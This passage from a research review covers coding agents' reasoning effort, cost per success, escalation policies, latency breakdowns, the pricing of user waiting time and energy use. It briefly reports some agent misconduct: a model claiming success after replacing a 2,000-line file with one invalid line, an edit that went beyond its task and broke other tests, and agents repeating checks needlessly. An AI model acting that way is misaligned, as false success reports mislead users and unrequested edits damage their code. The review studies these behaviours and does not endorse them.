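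Asking for absolute certainty led agents to check facts they had already established. One reran a passing test suite six times. Among all attempts with readable reasoning, those with three or more redundant checks cost about 18 times as much as those with none, took about three times as long, and succeeded no more often. The checks may not have caused the whole difference, since agents may also check more when an attempt is going badly. The effect of the certainty prompt is better evidence, because it comes from comparing the same tasks with and without the prompt.

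Prompting an agent to do less can also make its code worse. One prompt told the agent to make the smallest sufficient change and stop once the tests passed. This did no harm on well-specified tasks, but on a task with an ambiguous description, three of five attempts failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt. The agent had never opened the project file that contained the missing requirements.

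#### The harness changes the price of effort

Weinberger and Hozez also ran the same models and prompts in two harnesses, Claude Code and the smaller Pi. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with each request and took 2 to 7 times as many steps. Each success cost 5 to 30 times as much with Claude Code, although both harnesses solved nearly all the tasks. Half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's.

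The harness therefore affects how much a lower effort setting can save. The paper's controller chose the effort for each task. With Sonnet 5 on five small tasks, it cut the cost by about 19% in Claude Code and by about 75% in DeepSeek's harness, where the average fell from $0.28 to $0.07 per attempt. The saving was larger in DeepSeek's harness because it had requested intensive reasoning on every call by default. The agent solved every task under every condition in that harness, so the result doesn't show how much effort harder tasks need.

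### Effort on harder tasks

Weinberger and Hozez designed eight tasks to be deceptive or ambiguous, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 solved all eight at low effort. The test could therefore measure only the cost of more effort, not any improvement in success. Always using the highest setting raised the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8 times and produced one fewer success.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 5 at five effort levels on building the core of a business accounting system and a program for two-dimensional technical drawings. Opus 5 got full marks on both at every level, so the scores cannot show whether more effort improved the code. The accounting system took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.00 at low effort, compared with 24 minutes and $4.79 at max. The drawing program took 24 minutes and cost $6.95 at low, compared with 76 minutes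 and $15.93 at max.

On the drawing task, Opus scored 29 out of 31 and failed the same two checks at all five effort settings. This pattern led Liu and colleagues to discover that both checks were faulty, so the score had only seemed to leave room for improvement. Their results show how wasteful unnecessary effort can be, but they are not evidence that more effort fails to improve accuracy on harder work.

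Weinberger and Hozez selected 25 harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with an official fix that changes at least two files and 40 lines. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 attempted every task in Claude Code at three settings, making 150 attempts in all.

| Model and effort | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low | 17 of 25 | $0.75 |
| Opus 5, high | 18 of 25 | $1.89 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 16 of 25 | $3.62 |
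| Sonnet 5, low | 12 of 25 | $1.76 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 19 of 25 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet 5, xhigh | 17 of 25 | $3.00 |

There is no sign that more effort helped Opus (p = 1.0 for xhigh against low). Its scores varied about as much between effort levels as between two rounds at low effort, in the earlier of which it had solved 16. At xhigh, one of its attempts failed because an edit went beyond the task and broke other tests, and another ran out of time without producing a patch. All six attempts that timed out in the experiment were at high or xhigh.

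Sonnet solved seven tasks at high effort that it had failed at low effort, and lost none (p = 0.016). The additional spending was about $3.30 for each extra success. This was a secondary comparison. The planned main comparison, between low and xhigh, showed six gains and one loss, which is not significant (p = 0.125). Three of the six gains reappeared in repeated attempts. In all three, the low-effort patch had fixed only some of the places that needed changing, like the patch for the username bug that changes only one class. More effort plausibly helps with this kind of mistake, because the agent has more steps to search for related code.

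Switching models may be an alternative to raising the effort. In the table, Opus at low effort solved about as many tasks as Sonnet at high effort, for a third of the cost per success. The two differ by only two tasks out of 25, far too few to rank them. Opus may also have memorized more of the benchmark's leaked solutions.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reports the largest benefit from higher effort. Agents built the same web application, a board for team discussions, in 90 attempts. A person then tested 14 features and, when one failed, described the symptom and asked the agent to fix it, without suggesting how. With Opus 4.7, 5 of 18 attempts worked perfectly the first time at high effort, compared with 16 of 18 at xhigh. The total number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3, while the median cost rose by 9%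 to 29%, depending on the condition.

The small difference in cost may be partly due to how Mehta recorded it. The figures cover the whole session, including repairs after the first version, so the cost of the high-effort attempts also includes more repair work. This makes the figures a fair comparison of what it costs to get a working application, but they don't show how much more the model reasoned before it first delivered one. The user also saves the time needed to find and report the faults.

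The same improvement did not appear when the agent received a short instruction to make the interface look polished. Only one attempt in six was perfect at both high and xhigh effort. The more elaborate interfaces had new bugs, especially in dragging cards between columns.

All the attempts built the same application, so they provide little evidence about how effort affects other tasks. More than half of the first-time failures across the 90 attempts came from installing or packaging the software, often because a database component would not compile in a minimal environment. If xhigh only made the agent more likely to avoid a few such problems, the success rate would rise sharply on this task and perhaps barely change on another. Mehta also did not assign the settings at random, and one person graded every feature.

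Higher reasoning effort therefore seems to help when a model fails fairly often at low effort and its failures are omissions that another search or check could catch. Sonnet's incomplete patches and the installation faults in Mehta's application fit this description. Opus also failed a third of the 25 hard tasks at low effort, but it did no better at higher effort, so its results do not fit.

### Starting low and escalating

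If only some tasks need high effort, one could choose the setting for each task. Sun and colleagues first had the models choose, giving each one the task description and asking it to predict the lowest setting at which it would succeed. This was not consistently better than choosing settings at random.

They then tested a policy they call naïve laddering. The agent first tries the lowest setting and, if the result fails the benchmark's own check, starts afresh at the highest. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% with a single xhigh attempt to 88.6% and lowered its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3 rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost. All eight models solved more tasks, but the policy saved money for only four. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it cost 88.3% more than always using the highest setting.

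The policy's higher success rates were almost inevitable. They were calculated from attempts already recorded, without running the policy, and a task counts as solved if either the lowest or the highest setting solved it. The total therefore cannot be smaller than the number solved at the highest setting alone. The policy gets two attempts and a perfect verifier, while the fixed setting gets one attempt and no verifier.

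Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE records to make a fairer comparison, which also allows a second attempt at top effort. In every policy below, the model makes a second attempt only if the first fails the check. Each entry gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
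| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

(The top setting is xhigh for the first four models and max for GLM-5.2, which starts at high.)

Two attempts at top effort solved the most tasks for every model. Starting at low effort saves money but solves fewer tasks. Switching from "low, then top" to "top, then top" costs about $0.87 for each additional task solved with Luna, about $73 with Sol and about $127 with Sonnet 5. Luna almost never succeeds at low effort on these long tasks, so the money spent on its first attempt is nearly always wasted. Sol often does succeed at low effort, and the user then avoids the more expensive attempt.

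Weinberger and Hozez got a less favourable result from escalation. Their rule escalated when it detected signs of difficulty during the low-effort attempt, which is closer to what a real harness can do than using the benchmark's verdict. In a simulation on the 25 hard tasks, it escalated 64% to 68% of them. Sonnet's results were about the same as with xhigh on every task, and Opus's were worse than with low on every task.

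Part of the problem was that the rule escalated too often. Opus failed only 8 tasks at low effort, but the rule escalated on at least 16, so at least half of those escalations were on tasks Opus had already solved. On the study's own smaller tasks, escalation rarely started because the first patch usually passed the visible tests. Such a rule would have missed the failures on the ambiguous task.

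Even a perfect trigger, one that escalated only the failed tasks, would not have made escalation worthwhile for Opus. Opus solved 18 of the 25 tasks at low or xhigh, only one more than at low alone. If each escalated task costs as much as an average xhigh attempt, escalating the eight failures would raise the cost per success from $0.75 to about $1.74. For Sonnet, the same calculation also gives 18 solved tasks, six more than at low alone, at about $2.65 per success. That is cheaper than always using xhigh, at $3.00, but more expensive than always using high, which solved 19 tasks at $2.32 per success.

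The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Escalation needs a low-effort first attempt that often succeeds, a high-effort second attempt that can solve what the first could not, and a check that detects when the first has failed. Sun and colleagues assumed that such a check was available. On the hard tasks, Opus could not solve at high effort what it had failed at low effort, and on DeepSWE, Luna's low-effort attempts did not succeed often enough.

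Escalation also makes the user wait for both attempts whenever the first one fails. But when Sun and colleagues included the cost of waiting, Sol's saving on Terminal-Bench grew from 17.4% to 26.3%, because the many tasks solved at low effort finished sooner. For someone whose tasks nearly always need the second attempt, including that cost would make escalation compare less favorably.

### Score-against-cost curves

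Developers and independent testers increasingly publish curves that plot a model's score at each effort setting against its cost or token use. These curves are more current than the controlled experiments, but each point is an average over a whole benchmark. A rise from 60% to 65% could mean that the higher setting solved all the same tasks plus five more in every hundred, or that it solved fifteen new ones and failed ten that the lower setting had solved. The curves also usually compare single attempts, so they do not show whether two attempts at a lower setting would have done better for the same money.

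Price does not always reflect computation. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 67 on a coding index when it runs in Codex at max effort, two points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the cost per task was about the same. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, got the same score as Astra at more than twice the cost. Because the harnesses differ, that comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

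The names of the settings also do not correspond to fixed numbers of tokens. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* records single responses to one request for a drawing in SVG code. Astra wrote 1,906 tokens at low and 12,638 at max. Sol wrote 3,511 at medium, slightly fewer at high (3,454), and 16,180 at max.

A model update can also change the amount of reasoning, so someone who keeps the same setting may get a different amount of computation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), which reports on head-to-head contests between coding agents, finds that both 6.2 models reason far less than their opponents on the same tasks, whereas GPT-6 Astra had reasoned a typical amount. micjm interprets this as tuning to save money and describes the release as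 widely panned.

*CoworkerBench (2026)* tests newer models on office work instead of programming. Going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 percentage points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5, both statistically significant gains. But the number of reasoning tokens can be a poor guide to quality when comparing different models. Astra at low effort passed 55.1% of the time with an average of 6 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort passed 55.3% with an average of 41,299.

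Few of these curves show how long a user waits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does report times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times are simulated, and the tasks involve clicking through applications, so they cannot be used to estimate how long a code repair will take.

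## Timings and logs that show where the wait comes from

Finding out why a user waits requires separate timings for prefill, decoding and tool execution at each step. A model call may also wait in a queue at the provider before prefill begins.

A request here means one message from the user and everything the agent does before it returns a final answer. During a request, the agent may have to wait for permission to run a command. Between requests, it waits while the user reads, thinks and types.

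### Model calls dominate benchmark runs

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on their own server. They tested both models on five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with reasoning on and off. A gateway between the agent and the server recorded every model call, and the server logged the time each call spent in prefill and decoding.

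Model calls took between 71% and 98% of the run time, and tools took the rest. Tools took the largest share, 28.7%, on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks in which agents fetch many web pages. On the coding benchmarks, they took at most 17.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.6% on Terminal-Bench.

Decoding took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's time, and prefill took only 1.4% to 9.0%. Decoding therefore took at least about three quarters of the whole run on SWE-Bench Pro. Prefill took little time even though the average input was 54 to 560 times as long as the output, because 85% to 99.5% of the input was already in the prefix cache. The uncached input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long as the output.

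Turning reasoning off sometimes made runs much longer. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 steps with reasoning and 109 without it, and one run reached 786. Without reasoning, the model kept repeating edits that did not work, and 95.4% of its 2,757 edit calls failed. Failed attempts also tended to accumulate more text. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen with reasoning accumulated an average of 79,200 tokens of context in failed attempts and 44,400 in successful ones, so users probably wait longer for attempts that fail.

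#### A busy server

Yuan and colleagues measured these shares while running few enough agents at once for the server's memory to hold all their caches. They then raised the number of agents working on Terminal-Bench tasks with Qwen. The last column below follows from the share of each call they report for prefill.

| Agents at once | Input found in the cache | Tokens per second, per call | Prefill per call | Whole call |
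|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 | 0.5 s | 12 s |
| 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 | 2.2 s | 27 s |
| 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 | 3.5 s | 44 s |

Going from 15 agents to 20 overfilled the memory. The server then had to discard some agents' stored results and compute them again, which slowed decoding for the other agents. Each call took 33 seconds longer in the last row than in the first, and prefill accounts for only 3 of those seconds. *JS²* (2026), which proposes a scheduler for such servers, reports that when many requests arrive at once, queueing replaces decoding as the largest part of model time, while prefill stays small. The same request to the same model can therefore take several times as long when the server is busy.

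### Logs of daily use

Claude Code and Codex store a log of every session by default. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected these logs from their own day-to-day work. The data cover 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026, with about 357,000 steps and 433,000 tool calls.

Tool calls and times are equally uneven across requests. An average request took 8.8 steps and 10.8 tool calls, but the median request had only two tool calls, and one in ten had 30 or more.

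| | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 4.3 min | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Model | 1.7 min | 29 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min |
| Tools | 2.5 min | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min |

Across all requests, tools took 59.8% of the 2,783 hours of response time and the model took 41.0%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because the two sometimes overlap.) But the median request involved almost no tool time, so someone who asks a typical question waits mainly for the model. Most of the hours go to a small number of requests that run something slow. By the figures in the table, the shorter half of all requests can account for at most 8% of the total hours, while the longest 1% account for at least 10%.

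The developers in TraceLab are researchers who build and test computer systems, and they had long waits unusually often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive use of Claude Code and gives a similar median, about 45 seconds. Its 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The TraceLab researchers therefore waited about 45 minutes roughly ten times as often as Claude Code users in general, though the two datasets cover different periods and only one includes Codex.

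#### Inside a model call

The median step read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214. Outputs are short because the model often stops to call a tool.

In Codex, which has more detailed logs, the first token took an estimated 3.1 seconds and the rest followed at a median of 61 tokens per second. At that speed the median Codex output of 184 tokens takes 3 seconds, so about half of the model's time in a typical step passes before it produces anything. Prefill took up a far smaller share of the time in the benchmark runs. Queueing and loading stored context probably explain much of the difference, but Zhu and colleagues could not see inside the providers' servers. Over 8.8 steps, the waits for the first token add up to about 27 seconds.

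Long histories delay the first token and slow the decoding that follows. In Codex, as the input grew from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, the delay before the first token rose from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds, and the median decoding speed fell from 74 to 55 tokens per second.

#### A few slow tools

About 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took 85% of all tool time. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finished within a second and together used less than 1% of the time.

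A tool's name is a poor guide to how long it will run. Calls to Claude Code's command-line tool took from milliseconds, for listing a folder, to minutes, for running a test suite. In Codex, a tool called `write_stdin` accounted for three quarters of the measured tool time. The model uses it mostly to wait for a command that is already running, such as a long build or experiment.

#### Pauses, the cache and the bill

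The agents spent most of the session time waiting for people to send a new message. The median pause before a new message was 1.4 minutes, and one pause in ten exceeded 20 minutes. With each pause capped at an hour, pauses made up 64% of session time, tools 21% and the model 15%. Without the cap, pauses made up 92%, because people left sessions open for days.

Long pauses also make the next request slower and more expensive, because providers keep a prefix cache only for a limited time. Overall, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. The rate was 97.5% when a step followed a tool result but only 84.4% when it followed a message from the user. Misses began after gaps of about five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. After a miss, the server had to process the whole conversation again. The servers also processed some models' outputs as new input at the next step. As a result,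 they processed 5.3 times as many tokens as a perfect cache would have required.

Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping the cache for an hour instead of a minute would raise the share of input found in it from 85.4% to 98.6%, but the stored data of paused sessions would take up seven times as much space. Keeping it for five minutes would already raise the share to about 94%. A cache that survived every pause would have cut users' bills by at most 12.8%.

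At list prices, a request cost $1.01 on average and $0.33 at the median. Rereading cached history made up 59.5% of the total, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new input tokens, but there are far more of them. At Opus prices, the 126,000 cached tokens in a median Claude step cost 6.3 cents, the 857 new tokens 0.5 cents and the 252 output tokens 0.6 cents.

The stored history accounts for most of the bill but adds little to the wait. The output costs little in total but is slow to produce, so shortening the model's reasoning saves proportionally more time than money. Reducing the number of steps saves both time and money.

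### Why benchmarks and daily logs disagree

Tools took 60% of the time in daily use but at most 18% on the coding benchmarks. Calls that lasted more than a minute account for almost all of this gap. Without them, the tools' share in the TraceLab data falls from 60% to about 18%. The close match is partly luck, since the benchmark runs also contained some long calls.

Benchmark designers have good reason to avoid slow tasks, because they need to run hundreds of them many times. On short Python exercises, where running the code takes a moment, *JS²* puts the model's share of the wait at 99.87%. A time limit on each task also shortens the longest waits by cutting off any command that would run past it. Real projects, by contrast, may take half an hour to compile, and researchers often ask an agent to run an experiment and report the result.

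Some of the "tool" time in the daily logs is time spent waiting for a person, which did not happen in the benchmark runs. For Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues measured the time from the model's tool call to the returned result, which includes any delay before the user approved the command. Questions that the agent asks the user also count as tool calls. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but according to Anthropic, new users turn this off completely in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%.

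Codex logs record how long each command ran, which separates that time from the rest of the tool time. The rest was 18.6% of the total, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals caused the longest of these delays. If the share were the same for Claude Code, tools would still take up about 54% of the response time after removing it. But Claude Code accounts for roughly three quarters of the tool time, and its logs don't allow this check, so approvals could matter more than the Codex figure suggests.

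A slower model also makes tools a smaller share of the wait. In the concurrency test above, Qwen produced about 30 tokens per second even before the memory overflowed, half of Codex's speed in the logs. If model calls on a benchmark took half as long and the tools took the same time as before, an 18% share for tools would become 30%.

The result also depends on whether start-up time is counted. *AgentCgroup* (2026) included the time needed to start the agent and its isolated environment, which took 31% to 48% of the total. Model calls took 40% to 45%, and tools 13% to 24%. When start-up was excluded, tools averaged 20% of the remaining time with one model and 35% with another, and ranged from 0% to 86% on individual tasks. A developer who keeps one environment open all day waits for start-up only once, whereas a service that creates a new environment for each task adds that wait every time.

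Both Yuan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also count subagents as tools. A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job. On SWE-Bench Pro, each subagent that Qwen started took about 59 seconds on average, and a model was probably generating text for much of that time. The figures for tools therefore overstate how much time a faster computer for builds and tests could save.

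### What a minute of waiting costs a person

The waiting-cost formula used earlier charges every second of decoding at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, an assumption that strongly affects the results. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting that Sun and colleagues compared. Starting at low effort and escalating after a failure was 4.8% cheaper than always using xhigh when only the provider's bill was counted, and 19.5% cheaper when waiting was included. If only a quarter of the waiting time were lost to users, waiting's share of the cost would fall from 80% to 50%.

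Economists usually value time by its opportunity cost, meaning what the person could have earned by working instead. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) notes that they widely measure this by the wage before or after tax. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instead defines the price of latency as the amount a user would pay to get an answer one second sooner. An hourly wage of $33.54 implies just under one cent per second. A user might pay much less if they have other work to do, or much more if they are repairing a website that is down.

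The wage could also be too low. Sun and colleagues used the average for all occupations to avoid assuming who the user is. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour in one study and $50 in the next. The formula also leaves out the time spent running tools, which made up most of the response time in daily use.

#### What people do while they wait

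For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work, partly to catch mistakes, though many found its output hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Most people did more than one of these, so even one person's waits can't all be valued at the same rate.

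The researchers also observed 16 people who used agents to build small web applications or make short videos. The median wait was about 75 seconds. With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. Some answered work messages, while others shopped or looked at lunch menus.

According to older research on computer delays, which Pu and colleagues summarise, people keep their train of thought through a delay of about one second and lose attention after about ten. In research on interruptions, the main problem with leaving a task is the time needed to get back into it. But participants also described having to keep checking an agent after moving on to other work, because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. One interviewee often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

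Users can also spend the wait on the same task. Pu and colleagues built a side chat, called Sidecar, in which users could ask about the agent's decisions and prepare their next instruction while it worked. The share of time spent in other tabs fell to 13%. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5, and the rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3. The rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. The participants had little at stake in the assigned tasks, and the study measured their attention and opinions but not whether they finished sooner or produced better work.

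There is less evidence from ordinary work. In METR's more recent study, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, some participants found it hard to report how long a task took because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. It would be wrong to price the whole run at their wage, but the study did not measure how much of that time they spent on other work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared logs from programming software and found that developers who used AI tools returned to the software's window more often as the months passed, while other developers returned less often. In a survey, about as many people said that AI had increased their switching as said it had reduced it. Neither result separates waiting from other reasons to switch.

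Users sometimes lose patience with an agent and interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users interrupt between 5% and 9% of turns, so they interrupt about one turn in a hundred for one of these reasons.

#### People who run several agents

Someone who starts a second agent while the first one runs is not idle. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of Codex use in June 2026. Among users outside OpenAI, 67.4% of those with business accounts and 63.9% of those with personal accounts never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and they point out that its staff have unlimited use and are not typical.

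At the 99th percentile, OpenAI employees had agents running for a combined 71 hours a day. If all those hours were charged as waiting time at $33.54 an hour, one person's waiting would cost about $2,400 a day, which is unrealistic because nobody can wait 71 hours in a day. Charging the full wage makes more sense for the majority who run one agent at a time, but they may still be reading, writing or attending a meeting while it works.

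#### A price that depends on the length of the wait

A more realistic formula would include both the part of the wait that the user loses and the time needed to return to the task:

cost of waiting = wage × (share of the wait lost × length of the wait + time to resume)

Suppose that a developer who switches to other work can use three quarters of the wait productively but needs two minutes to get back into the task. Both values are invented, since none of the studies measured them. For a one-minute wait, watching the agent costs 56 cents and switching costs $1.26. For a 20-minute wait, watching costs $11.18 and switching costs $3.91. The two options cost the same at 2 minutes and 40 seconds. If the developer always picks the less expensive option, each extra minute of waiting costs 56 cents up to that point and 14 cents after it.

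Under these assumptions, the full wage is a reasonable price for the short waits that make up most requests, but much too high for long runs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers usually gave agents small production-software jobs that took a few dozen seconds to a minute, though some prototypes took 20 to 25 minutes. Raising the effort setting could therefore cost the user more when it lengthens a wait from 30 to 90 seconds than when it lengthens a run from 20 to 23 minutes.

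Users need to know how long a wait will be to choose well between watching the agent and leaving. One interviewee told Pu and colleagues that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". An accurate estimate could help users waste less time waiting, even if the agent were no faster. The researchers had a language model predict the length of each wait from its first moments, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long.

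## Measurements of energy use

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A computer that draws 1,000 watts uses 1,000 joules per second, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh) per hour, which is 3,600 kilojoules (kJ). Since energy is power multiplied by time, attempts that take longer tend to use more energy. But attempts that take equally long can differ greatly in energy use, depending on the hardware and how many requests share it. Published figures also depend on the measurement boundary, which is the set of machine parts the experimenters counted.

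### What the measurement includes

Many studies read only the energy counters built into the GPUs, the chips that run the model. Others also read the counters in the CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the harness and its tools. Sensors for the whole machine also measure the energy used by the fans, the power supply and the circuit boards, but not by the building's cooling.

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used all three methods at once on a server with two GPUs and two large CPUs while it ran a coding agent. The whole machine drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs drew 785 watts, the CPUs 333, the memory 14 and everything else 274, about half of which went to the fans. GPU counters alone would have missed 44% of the energy. For the other workloads tested, they would have missed 41% to 45%, but the share would be different on a server with smaller CPUs.

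Studies also differ in how they treat idle power. *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025) subtracts the 54 watts that its workstation's processors drew when idle. Over a 24-minute attempt, this removes about 78 kJ from a total of 286 kJ, leaving 208 kJ. The subtraction makes sense for a computer that would be on anyway, but it understates the energy use of a server that runs only to serve agents.

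### Energy per token and energy per solved task

Energy per token is easy to measure, but a user cares about the energy it takes to get a working program, which is the energy counterpart of cost per success:

energy per solved task = energy per token × tokens per attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

A change that lowers the first term can raise the second or lower the probability of success. Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, using two models with each weight stored in 4, 8 or 16 bits. Fewer bits mean less data to read for every token. When they replayed the same recorded model calls, the 4-bit version used 10% to 25% less energy than the 8-bit one. But when four agents at a time worked on real tasks, with enough memory for all of them, the 4-bit version used 49% more energy per solved task. This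 happened with both models.

With one of these models, Devstral Small, the 4-bit agents wrote about twice as many tokens as the 8-bit agents and solved 40 of 96 tasks instead of 48. On one data-analysis task, both versions made a tool call with an invalid argument. The 8-bit version removed the argument and finished in four steps and 395 tokens. The 4-bit version repeated the call until it reached its limit of 250 steps, and wrote 17,735 tokens. Choosing the precision with the lowest energy per token would have used 45.6% more energy per solved task than choosing the best setting that met the study's requirements for speed and success.

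Energy per attempt can be just as misleading. Tripathy and colleagues ran two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, in four harnesses on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the larger model, attempts used an average of 23 kJ in OpenHands and 216 kJ in AutoCodeRover, but neither combination solved any tasks. Only AutoCodeRover with the smaller model did, solving an average of two tasks at 208 kJ per attempt, or about 1.4 kWh per solved task. Some of the low-energy attempts in another harness ended early because the prompt was too long for the model, and others ended with a report of success after the model had replaced a 2,000-line file with a single invalid line.

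### One coding agent on its own server

Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one at a time and with reasoning on. The average task used 2,989 kJ, or 0.83 kWh, which is about 35 minutes at 1,406 watts. If electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, the average task costs about 12 cents in electricity. Luo and colleagues give no success rate, so the energy per solved task is unknown. If the agent solved half the tasks, it would be 1.66 kWh.

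Later steps generally used more energy than earlier ones because they took longer as the history grew, while the machine's power draw hardly changed during an attempt. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model ran and about 150 watts while the agent waited for a tool. Their average was 785 watts, so they must have been idle for only a small part of the time.

Luo and colleagues measured a model's energy use with reasoning turned on and off, using mathematics problems, not coding tasks. On AIME problems, the model averaged 10,506 tokens and 313 kJ with reasoning, and 5,991 tokens and 178 kJ without it. On an easier set, it averaged 1,800 tokens and 54 kJ with reasoning, and 1,488 tokens and 44 kJ without it. The energy per token differed by less than 0.4%, so for a single answer, energy rose in proportion to length. A coding agent may behave differently, because turning reasoning off can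 make it take many more steps. The measurements also don't show whether the longer answers were more often correct.

#### Where the factor of 63 comes from

In the paper, the server used 63 times as much energy per output token when running the agent as when busy with chat requests. The table shows why. The agent's speed and the power for mathematics were calculated from the paper's other figures.

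| Workload | Power of the whole machine | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 1,406 W | 24 | 58.4 J |
| Mathematics with reasoning, one problem at a time | 1,430 W | 48 | 29.8 J |
| Chat, 1 new request per second | 1,185 W | 401 | 3.0 J |
| Chat, 16 new requests per second | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.9 J |

The machine drew nearly the same power in every case, so the energy per token depended mostly on how many tokens it produced each second. The mathematics problems, which involved no tools and no growing history, used 32 times as much energy per token as busy serving, mainly because without batching each reading of the weights produced only one token. The coding agent used only about twice as much energy per token as the mathematics problems, which gives roughly the reported 63 times as much as busy serving.

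The factor of 32 may be somewhat too high. Luo and colleagues say the busy server decoded up to about 20 requests in parallel. At 48 tokens per second each, that would give 960 tokens per second, not 1,494, so either more requests were running at once or the two figures count different things. At 960 tokens per second, the factor would be about 21, and batching would still matter far more than anything specific to agents.

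The remaining factor of two comes from processing new input, decoding with a long history and waiting for tools. Since the GPUs were rarely idle, waiting probably accounts for little of it. Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, found a related effect in ten small models, where a prefill that used more energy also raised the energy of each token generated afterwards, by 1.3% to 51.8% depending on the model.

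#### What this implies for commercial services

Commercial providers batch requests from many users, so an attempt with a model of this size would probably use far less than 0.83 kWh on their servers. If batching cut energy use by the full factor of 32, the same attempt would use about 26 watt-hours (Wh). Coding agents are unlikely to save that much, because their long histories limit how many agents can share a server, as in the concurrency test described earlier. Providers may also run much larger models on different hardware, so neither number is an estimate for Claude or GPT.

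Abkin and colleagues measured energy use when real agents share a GPU. With Qwen3.5-9B in its 8-bit version, going from four agents at a time to 16 lowered the energy per solved task from 32.6 to 24.0 kJ. With Devstral Small it rose from 89.2 to 115.3 kJ, because the agents solved fewer tasks, although that difference could be due to chance. These runs probably understate the benefit of batching on a busy service. Each run had only 16 tasks and continued until the last agent stopped, so near the end one agent had the GPU to itself.

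### The same benchmark on a laptop

In *AGENTSTOP*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on an Apple laptop with an M1 Max chip. Attempts used 2.7 Wh on average, about 1/300 of what Luo and colleagues measured on their server. Failed attempts averaged 3.0 Wh and successful ones 1.5 Wh.

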